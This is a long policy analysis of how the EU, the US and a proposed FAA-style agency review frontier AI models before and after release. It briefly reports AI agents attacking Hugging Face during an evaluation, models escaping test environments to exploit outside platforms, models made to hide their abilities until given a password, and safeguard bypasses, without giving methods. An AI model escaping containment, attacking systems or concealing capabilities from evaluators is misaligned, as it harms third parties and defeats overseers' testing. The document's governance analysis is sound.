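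A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

That equals about 11 days of the company's turnover. A long delay to an important launch could easily cost a leading developer more, so losing access to the EU market is probably the stronger deterrent. Fines are also slow, because the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes.

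### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that released a model before August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, so the rules don't yet fully apply to some older models still in use.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday.

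Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

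The requests came soon after the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents at large AI companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the Act. If that report is correct, the reporting duty worked at least once, though Hugging Face had itself made the incident public.

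On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports. The Commission already has a legal right to full access to the most advanced models, but according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is still building the secure facilities where it will test them itself.

Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It said the replies concerned safety and security, but according to Mondaq, the group of more than 30 had been asked about copyright and training data. A request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model since then.

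### A launch on a Monday

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code trains a model with 10^26 operations over 100 days and releases it in the EU some months later. At a steady pace, training passes 10^25 operations on day 10. The developer knows this from its own plans, so its two weeks to notify the Commission probably start before training does. By the release, the Commission should therefore have known for months that a large model was coming.

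On Monday the Commission should also receive the Model Report, or at least the interim version. Unless the developer has offered earlier access, officials won't have tested the model themselves, and what they know about its dangers will come almost entirely from the developer. They will know less if the developer hasn't signed the Code, because the Act itself requires developers to hand over technical documentation only on request. If the model is below the threshold but turns out to be exceptionally capable, its developer may not realise that the model qualifies until after the launch, and then has two more weeks to notify the Commission.

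| When | What the Commission could do or receive |
|---|---|
| Monday | Request a restriction or withdrawal. In an urgent case with signs of a breach, order interim measures |
| From Monday | Demand documents or access to the model, with a deadline that it sets |
| Within 2 to 15 days of learning of a serious incident | Receive the developer's first report |
| Monday three weeks later | Receive the full Model Report, if the developer used the extra 15 business days |
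| At least 21 days after sending preliminary findings | Impose a fine |

The law would let the Commission act on the first day, but the Commission would need a reason, and it would have little information by then except the developer's own account. An obvious breach, such as launching without safety testing, could be enough. So could a warning from an employee through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, or findings from a foreign institute that had tested the model before release. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) gives companies that build on a model another way to report its developer, but they would usually need to work with the model for some time first.

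Without such a tip, the Commission would have to investigate. It was still reviewing the replies to its first requests seven weeks after sending them. It could move faster with a single dangerous model, but arranging access, running tests and checking the results would probably take weeks, during which the model would be on sale.

If the developer hosts the model, the delay does limited harm, because the company can cut off European customers within hours of a request, though people outside the EU could still use it, including to attack European targets. If the developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copies the same day. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a first download in the EU as placing a model on the market, just like access through a programming interface, so the same duties and powers apply. But withdrawing the model would only stop the developer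 from distributing more copies. Of the Commission's powers here, only interim measures before the release could prevent the harm, and the Commission would have to find a breach of the Act before anyone outside the company had used the model.

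## United States, 2026: federal review without a public register

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend two frontier models three days after their launch, and persuaded OpenAI to delay a general release by about two weeks. The EU could order such a suspension only after at least a preliminary finding that the developer had broken the AI Act. American officials had no comparable law, no register and no published criteria. They used voluntary agreements, private requests and an export-control order.

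### The cancelled signing

Federal testing before release began with agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic began taking part in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies joined in May 2026, when CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and its leadership has been unsettled. One director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days, and White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

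Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April led officials to consider stronger measures. In May a White House adviser said that developers should have to prove their models safe "just like an FDA drug". Officials soon backed away from the idea, and the administration drafted an order for voluntary review instead.

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign the order on 21 May, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. His supporters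 disagreed about it. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

The draft allowed for 90 days of government access before release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if reviewers took 90 days over each model, about six would be under review at any time. The order Trump signed on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, cut the period to 30 days, which would reduce that number to about two.

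### Executive Order 14409

Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the Federal Register prints the order, concerns the defence of the government's own computer networks. Section 3 deals with frontier models. A developer that chose to take part would go through these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
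2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmarking process that measures the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
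5. The developer releases the model more widely. Nothing in the order requires officials to approve this.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so a developer could keep to the 30-day limit and still wait much longer before releasing the model to the public.

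The order defines a covered model only by this procedure. A developer can work out from its training plans whether a model will cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but not whether it will meet a classified test of capability. The advantage of a capability test is that it can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. However, the order's test could miss a model that is poor at hacking but able to help someone make a pathogen, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

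The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, identifies other ways the scheme could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal computers would also be an attractive target for spies and criminals because they would hold sensitive details about many companies' models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Some of the agencies that review frontier models are therefore also seeking to use them.

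Section 3(c) of Trump's executive order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that Trump would in any case have needed authority from an existing or new statute to create such a requirement lawfully. Another clause says that the order gives nobody any right enforceable in court, so a developer can't use it to make officials decide on time or explain their decisions.

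### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and almost two months before the voluntary framework was due. Like their September successors, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was on general sale, while a small number of trusted partners had access to Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity.

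On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to stop foreign nationals from using them, whether abroad or in the United States. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the method exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. It still added a filter, which it says blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. All of this comes from Anthropic,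 whose product was at stake. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the directive to concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a perceived flaw.

That disagreement was partly about whether to judge the gap in Fable 5's safeguards against the help older models already give or against a fixed limit. A register could settle in advance which standard applies. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, and has proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easy it is to find.

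The legal basis for the directive is doubtful. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls the export regulations a "strained fit" and points out that the Commerce bureau in charge has said that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a release. The Commerce Department could in principle have classified the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

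Anthropic worked with officials to get the controls lifted. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Some earlier users of Mythos 5 remained without access. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for its other American and foreign partners, so officials kept a say in which customers could use the model after the formal order had ended.

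In the same announcement, Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give designated officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, let officials test the new safeguards, and send them its threat reports before publication.
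- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and doesn't say that the government demanded them in exchange for lifting the controls, though the timing makes some kind of bargain plausible. The company also asked for the rules to become strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, which would protect it from being singled out again.

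### The GPT-5.6 approvals

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at first to a few government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

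The preview began on 26 June, the same day the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies had access and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's own announcement makes a weaker claim, describing trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

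Officials may have been able to strike companies off the list, which would have given them control over the release customer by customer, or OpenAI may only have been notifying them. The reported request for "government-approved" partners suggests they had this control, but it comes from a single source.

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. The company said government control over access should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It presented the preview as the best route to a broad release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for that release. GPT-5.6 went on public sale the next day, 13 days after the preview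 began.

The delay to GPT-5.6 was shorter than Fable 5's suspension, and it was less disruptive because nobody had yet built a business on the model. Earlier intervention may therefore cause less disruption for everyone. But OpenAI received only a request, so it had no formal decision to dispute, whereas Anthropic had received a binding order that cited an area of law.

### The unpublished framework

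The agencies had until 1 August to produce the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

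The next day, officials went through the document with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who were briefed on that meeting and spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but the framework has no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
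- Open models are outside the framework, which expressly does not restrict them once they have been released.
- During the government's 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to their final form.

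The phrase "national security risks" could cover more than the cyber capabilities in the order, but determining whether it does requires the full text. Because the request is for nearly finished models, a developer has to hold back a finished model while officials examine it, and so bears the whole cost of the delay.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw published weights after a late review. The administration may have excluded them to avoid burdening American open developers competing with Chinese ones. The most capable American models are mostly closed, but if a developer published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5, this framework would apparently not cover them.

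Smaller companies have a different complaint. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms that were not briefed may decline to take part because they know too little about the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the text. A new company would have to plan a launch without knowing a threshold that its largest competitors had helped discuss.

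Outsiders can't judge how the reviews are going. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its own assessments of models. If so, the public now gets less information about federal testing than it did before the order.

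### Access for British testers

It is also unclear whether the framework limits what developers may share with foreign governments. Britain's AISI normally receives leading models before release under voluntary arrangements, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

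Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to Astra is consistent with that policy only if American testers had already finished testing the model.

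The policy then changed, again without a public document. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access (relayed in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Two days later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished framework left unresolved. A developer that followed the September request would have lost a set of outside tests. An American register would also have lost useful evidence, because AISI has published some of the most detailed results on frontier models' cyber abilities.

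### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump met industry executives at the White House and concluded what he calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* describes the arrangement as voluntary, with stronger internal controls and external safety audits. It covers how companies govern themselves, so customers cannot use it to find out which models the government has reviewed.

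On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Townhall, a conservative outlet, reports in *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) that the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related break-ins, bypassed safeguards and other failures. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should have in overseeing it. Counted from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

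The group held its first meeting in mid-October and adopted a charter. It asked the president's council of science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState. These areas go well beyond the cyber benchmark in the June order. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Nothing in the accord as reported would let the government punish a company that stayed silent, although the Commerce Department showed in June that it could find a legal tool when it wanted to act.

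In an interview before his appointment, Clayton rejected a pause in development and said that consumer protection and product liability laws could already deal with harm from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will also examine existing laws before it recommends how the government should respond to threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The review could clarify companies' legal risks, but consumer protection and liability laws mostly work after someone has been hurt and don't determine whether a developer may launch a model.

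Clayton also compared AI to aviation and to the financial markets he once supervised, where he said the government had promoted growth and safety together, according to Asianet Newsable. The two examples suggest different kinds of register. American regulators must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. For a public sale of shares, they mainly check that the company has disclosed what investors need to know and don't judge whether the shares are a good investment. Clayton did not say which he would prefer for frontier models.

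### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics across the political spectrum call the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the fullest case, writing for the liberal Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now sets a standard, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they can release a model, and that every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

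Conner worries about favouritism as well as delay. Officials who choose trusted partners in secret could give one political party's campaign an advanced model and refuse it to the other's, or hold back one company's product while a competitor's went on sale. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He is suspicious partly because of the administration's record with Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian".

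The administration responds that companies take part voluntarily. The order explicitly disclaims any licence, and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman calling it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Axios' source on GPT-5.6 denied that the government was becoming more heavy-handed and said it had intervened only because the model had "Mythos-like" capabilities.

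Conner's evidence does not establish his claim that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years before the June directive, and Anthropic says a reported weakness in the safeguards prompted the directive, not a refusal to cooperate. No developer is known to have refused a review of a covered model, so it is unclear whether refusing would bring a penalty or what the penalty would be.

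A company can feel pressure to comply even if no competitor has been punished for refusing. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, and a longer interruption would have cost it far more than a limited preview. Formally, American developers may release any model until an authority blocks it. But launching a closed model at the level of Mythos 5 without federal consent would be a large commercial risk, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description for that narrow group. The term fits open models and less advanced closed ones poorly, because the framework appears to leave them alone.

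Some supporters of federal review dislike the secrecy as much as opponents of review do. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the mild order that Trump first declined to sign was worth its drawbacks, because without settled rules the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Conner concedes that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

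### What a formal applicant would get

Medicines regulation shows what the American procedure lacks, even if its timetable would be far too slow for AI.

| | Company applying to list a medicine | Developer in the US review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The FDA publishes its standard of evidence, and Australia's PBAC considers effectiveness, safety and cost-effectiveness | A classified cyber threshold, and a framework that only some companies have seen |
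| Deadline | The FDA aims to decide in ten months, or six for priority drugs | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners, with no stated consequence if officials want longer |
| Reasons | The FDA tells the company what is wrong with its application, and PBAC publishes its reasons | The order requires none |
| Appeal | A company that the FDA refuses can ask for a hearing and go to court | The order creates no appeal and no enforceable rights |
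| Public result | Anyone can check whether a medicine is approved or subsidised | Neither side has to say that a review took place |

A formal register can still leave parts of the review process secret. China's regulator keeps its own tests secret and never publishes refusals. But a Chinese applicant can read the national standard, resubmit after a failure and show customers a filing number when the process is complete. An American developer that completes the federal review gets no public entry.

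Officials have a good reason to keep their test questions secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria. De Mooy points out that the United States has long published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI by publishing which capabilities trigger a review and what evidence officials need. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an August letter in which five Democratic senators asked for much the same information. They also asked which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part and how a developer could appeal. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models.

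De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a named legal power. Each review would end with written reasons for one of five results: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a stated law. OpenAI had no such assurance in June, when it could tell customers only that it hoped for a broad release in the coming weeks.

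If the government has too few reviewers, automatic release could let a dangerous model reach the public when the review deadline passes. De Mooy's rule seems tolerable for hosted models but much harder to defend for open weights. An authority that reviewed open weights would probably want to pause the deadline until it had finished its tests.

De Mooy would let a developer appeal to another government authority, with a written explanation that leaves out only what must stay secret for national security. An appeal would also have to be fast to be useful. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and few courts would have decided a contested case about classified evidence in that time. Anthropic had released its successor, Fable 5.1, by the start of September.

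## A design for full approval, and the arguments over it

None of the Chinese, European or American systems requires a developer to pass a published test of dangerous capabilities before launch. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, which he wrote in 2024 as an undergraduate at Harvard, is the most detailed published plan for a system that would. He modelled it mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of airliner.

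The plan has two main approval gates. A developer would need permission from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration before training a large model and again before deploying it.

### From consultation to withdrawal

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations over 100 days and then sell access through a website and a programming interface. The procedure below is Salvador's, but the company and its results are imaginary.

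While the company is still designing the model, it talks informally with the agency about which features the company could show to be safe and when it hopes to launch. This stage ends when the company reports how much computation it plans to use. This model needs approval because its planned computation meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to its purpose). The agency could also require approval for a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.

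The agency then sets up a board of independent machine-learning experts and its own senior officials. To get permission to train, the company submits:

- the model's design, its training data and its planned deployment environment, meaning who will use it and how;
- a schedule of the computation;
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints during training;
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecasts;
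- security plans for the data centres and for everyone with access to the weights.

The board examines the forecasts most closely because they determine how much protection the training run needs. A company pays for unnecessary security if it overestimates the model's capability, and may have to stop training partway through if it underestimates it. Salvador wants to require approval this early because thieves can steal a model as soon as its weights exist, even if the company never releases it.

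Suppose the company forecasts that the model will solve 15 to 25 percent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, but the model solves 38 percent. The company must then revise its later forecasts and, if they are now much higher, strengthen its security. The board can halt training if it would not have authorised the run on the new forecasts.

During the same 100 days, the agency writes a list of requirements for deployment, called the certification basis, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. Aviation requirements are very exact. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators also add special conditions for novel designs, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380. If the AI model proved able to use the web by itself, the agency might require it to obey websites' instructions to automated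 visitors. Salvador doesn't supply a full set of requirements for AI, which he expects would be longer than his whole report.

After training, the company runs the experiments, using any methods its future users could apply to get the most out of the model. The agency watches some of them, repeats a sample that it may keep secret from the company, and adds its own private tests. If a requirement is too broad for any single test, the company can combine several results in a structured argument, as in a safety case.

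Suppose the agency requires the model to refuse at least 99 percent of requests for help making a pathogen, and the model refuses only 97 percent. The company can offer more evidence, retrain the model, or ask for a narrower permission, such as one to sell only to vetted laboratories. If it retrains the model, it has to repeat a large sample of the earlier tests, so the narrower permission may be quicker.

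Once the board is satisfied, the agency issues a deployment card that states where and how the company may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure. An agency using this design could issue two cards for one set of weights, which would suit a pair like Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The approval doesn't need regular renewal, but the company and the agency keep testing the model with the newest ways of increasing its abilities. The company reports harmful incidents and near misses, and tells the agency before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem. Inspectors visit, and the agency can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the approval.

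### Risk before release

The biggest change since 2024 is that models have caused harm before their release. Salvador graded the obstacles to his plan as shallow, blurry or deep. He rated secret deployment, including internal use, as deep, meaning that approval could not succeed without much more work on it. But he was mainly worried about companies that break the rules. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and under his plan evaluations take place between the two gates, so a company could follow the plan and still cause a similar incident while gathering evidence for its application.

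The plan calls for dangerous experiments to be run in isolated environments, but isolation has proved unreliable. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), a Random Lengths News article that closely follows the state governor's announcement, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In November, the governor released recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

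An updated design would probably require a company to get a third permission before letting a new model act on its own internally. The training authorisation could include this permission by stating which checkpoints may run as agents, which networks they may reach and who can shut them down. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes an earlier step, in which high-risk organisations register their research plans with an authority before starting work. Automation could keep that screening quick, but the paper concedes that the effects of research are hard to predict.

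The threshold has also become outdated. Salvador cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace has continued for the 28 months since August 2024, performance that took 10^26 operations then would now take about 9 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 2^3.5), which is below even the EU's threshold.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It does not use training computation, which it gives as its example of a measure that stopped working well. An agency could apply the benchmark definition before deployment, but before training there is no model to test, so it would still have to rely on planned computation and the company's forecasts.

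Two of the plan's other assumptions look weaker now. Salvador expected a new generation of models every one or two years and only a few applications at a time, but by May 2026 companies had released six models in three months. He also thought secret training runs would be easy to catch, partly because an executive order required owners to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

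### What the dossier would hold

The plan spreads its evidence over several documents. The table gathers it into one dossier and shows which items come from the plan and which come from other regulators' suggestions.

| Part | Contents | In *Certified Safe* | Inferred from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Products, classes of customer, and the tools the model can reach | The planned deployment environment | Specific permitted uses, as on a medicine's label |
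| Capability tests | Forecasts, checkpoint results and final results, with the methods testers used to raise scores | All of it | A rule on how to score cheating, written before the tests |
| Safeguard tests | How well refusals and filters resist attack | Experiments on safeguards | A limit on refusals of harmless requests, as in China's standard |
| Security | Protection of weights, code, data centres and staff accounts | All of it | Nothing further |
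| Safety case | The argument that connects the results to the claim of safety | Structured arguments for the broader requirements | One argument for the whole deployment, as in other safety-critical industries |
| Monitoring plan | Retests, incident reports, and how the company would withdraw the model | Instructions that the agency writes | A first draft from the applicant |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that companies can release a model in many ways and that its later effects are uncertain. The safety case should therefore name one form of release.

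Large developers already prepare some of this material for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's promise to test capabilities and safeguards before deployment, after which senior leaders make a "go/no-go decision". But the assessment gives Amazon only 10 percent for having designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk. An outside panel would provide that challenge, and much of the dossier it needs would already exist.

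### What the review panel would need

Under the plan, the board can bring in any consultants it wants. A board of mostly machine-learning experts would need them to judge claims about pathogens, network defence and human behaviour. Recruitment would be difficult. Salvador cites figures showing that about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 9 percent of all doctorate holders. He suggests borrowing academics for particular projects and letting trusted companies run more of the routine tests.

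Reviewers would have full access to the weights, so they could repeat any of the company's experiments. They would also need proof that they were testing the right model. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and researchers have shown that a developer can make a model hide its abilities until someone enters a password. Salvador suggests technical checks that link the submitted model to the supervised training run, but he doesn't consider the problem solved. He also wants protection and rewards for whistleblowers, since it was a Volkswagen employee who finally told regulators about the devices.

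His main safeguard against conflicts of interest is a waiting period before agency staff can join a frontier developer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also recommends waiting periods for its proposed regulator. It adds that panels should be drawn from several interest groups and that the regulator should employ technical staff, so that it depends less on industry's expertise. Medicines regulation and the EU's rules suggest adding public declarations of shareholdings and recent contracts. A panel that excluded everyone with industry experience would struggle to find members, so it would probably have to accept some ties and bar members from cases that affect their clients or competitors.

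Applicants would mark confidential material, and the agency would limit how many staff could reach the weights. The FAA has a similar arrangement, with exemptions from freedom-of-information law for aircraft designs. An AI panel would also need some members with security clearance. It could publish its criteria and keep its test questions secret, as De Mooy recommends for the American reviews.

*Certified Safe* has no rules on published reasons, dissent or appeal, so those rules have to come from elsewhere. A panel reviewing AI models could publish its reasons, as Australia's PBAC does, and its vote, as the FDA's advisory committees do, along with a short statement from any minority. It would leave out only details that would help an attacker. Buyers would learn much more from a divided approval with reasons than from a list that only names the approved models.

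An appeal against a refusal can proceed while the model stays off the market, but an appeal against a withdrawal is harder to design because the model may be dangerous while the hearing takes place. Under California's recommendations, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an emergency order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the immediate danger had passed. The state legislature would have to approve any such power.

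The plan would let a company keep its model on sale after a small safety fix while it repeated some of the tests. Larger changes need a clearer rule, and the FDA's idea of agreeing in advance which changes need permission would suit models well. New weights, a new class of customer, or a tool that lets the model act on other people's computers should probably require a fresh review.

### The case for approval

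Sexton (2026) wrote *Check Before Launch* for Third Way, a centre-left American think tank. He wants officials or licensed private auditors to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release, and to keep it off the market if it fails. His main argument is that voluntary review is too fragile, because a company can leave whenever it likes and CAISI, the federal testing centre, has a budget of only $15 million. He wants at least $100 million a year, which is still only about 2 percent of what the FDA budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024.

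Sexton also argues that the government already decides which models can launch, but without predictable rules. The Fable 5 suspension followed a report from another company, not a systematic comparison of models. He asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI after a similar report. Under his proposal, evaluations would continue after release, and the public would see as much of the reasoning as possible. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit, and people who defend critical infrastructure would get access first.

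He supports the proposal by saying the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. He also says he doesn't want a standing government veto, but an official who can keep a failed model off the market has one. The real difference from the current system would be the limits on the veto's use.

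The more basic case for acting before release is that companies get most of the profit from a model while the public bears much of the risk. Courts can make a company pay for harm afterwards, but Salvador argues that victims would struggle to prove negligence when nobody fully understands how a model works, and that a large enough disaster could bankrupt the company before it had compensated them. He adds that liability gives a company little reason to develop better safety methods, since courts are unlikely to find it negligent if it did what its competitors do.

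Congress has several proposals for testing before deployment, but as Tam, in *United States*, notes, none has become law.

### No agreed standard of safety

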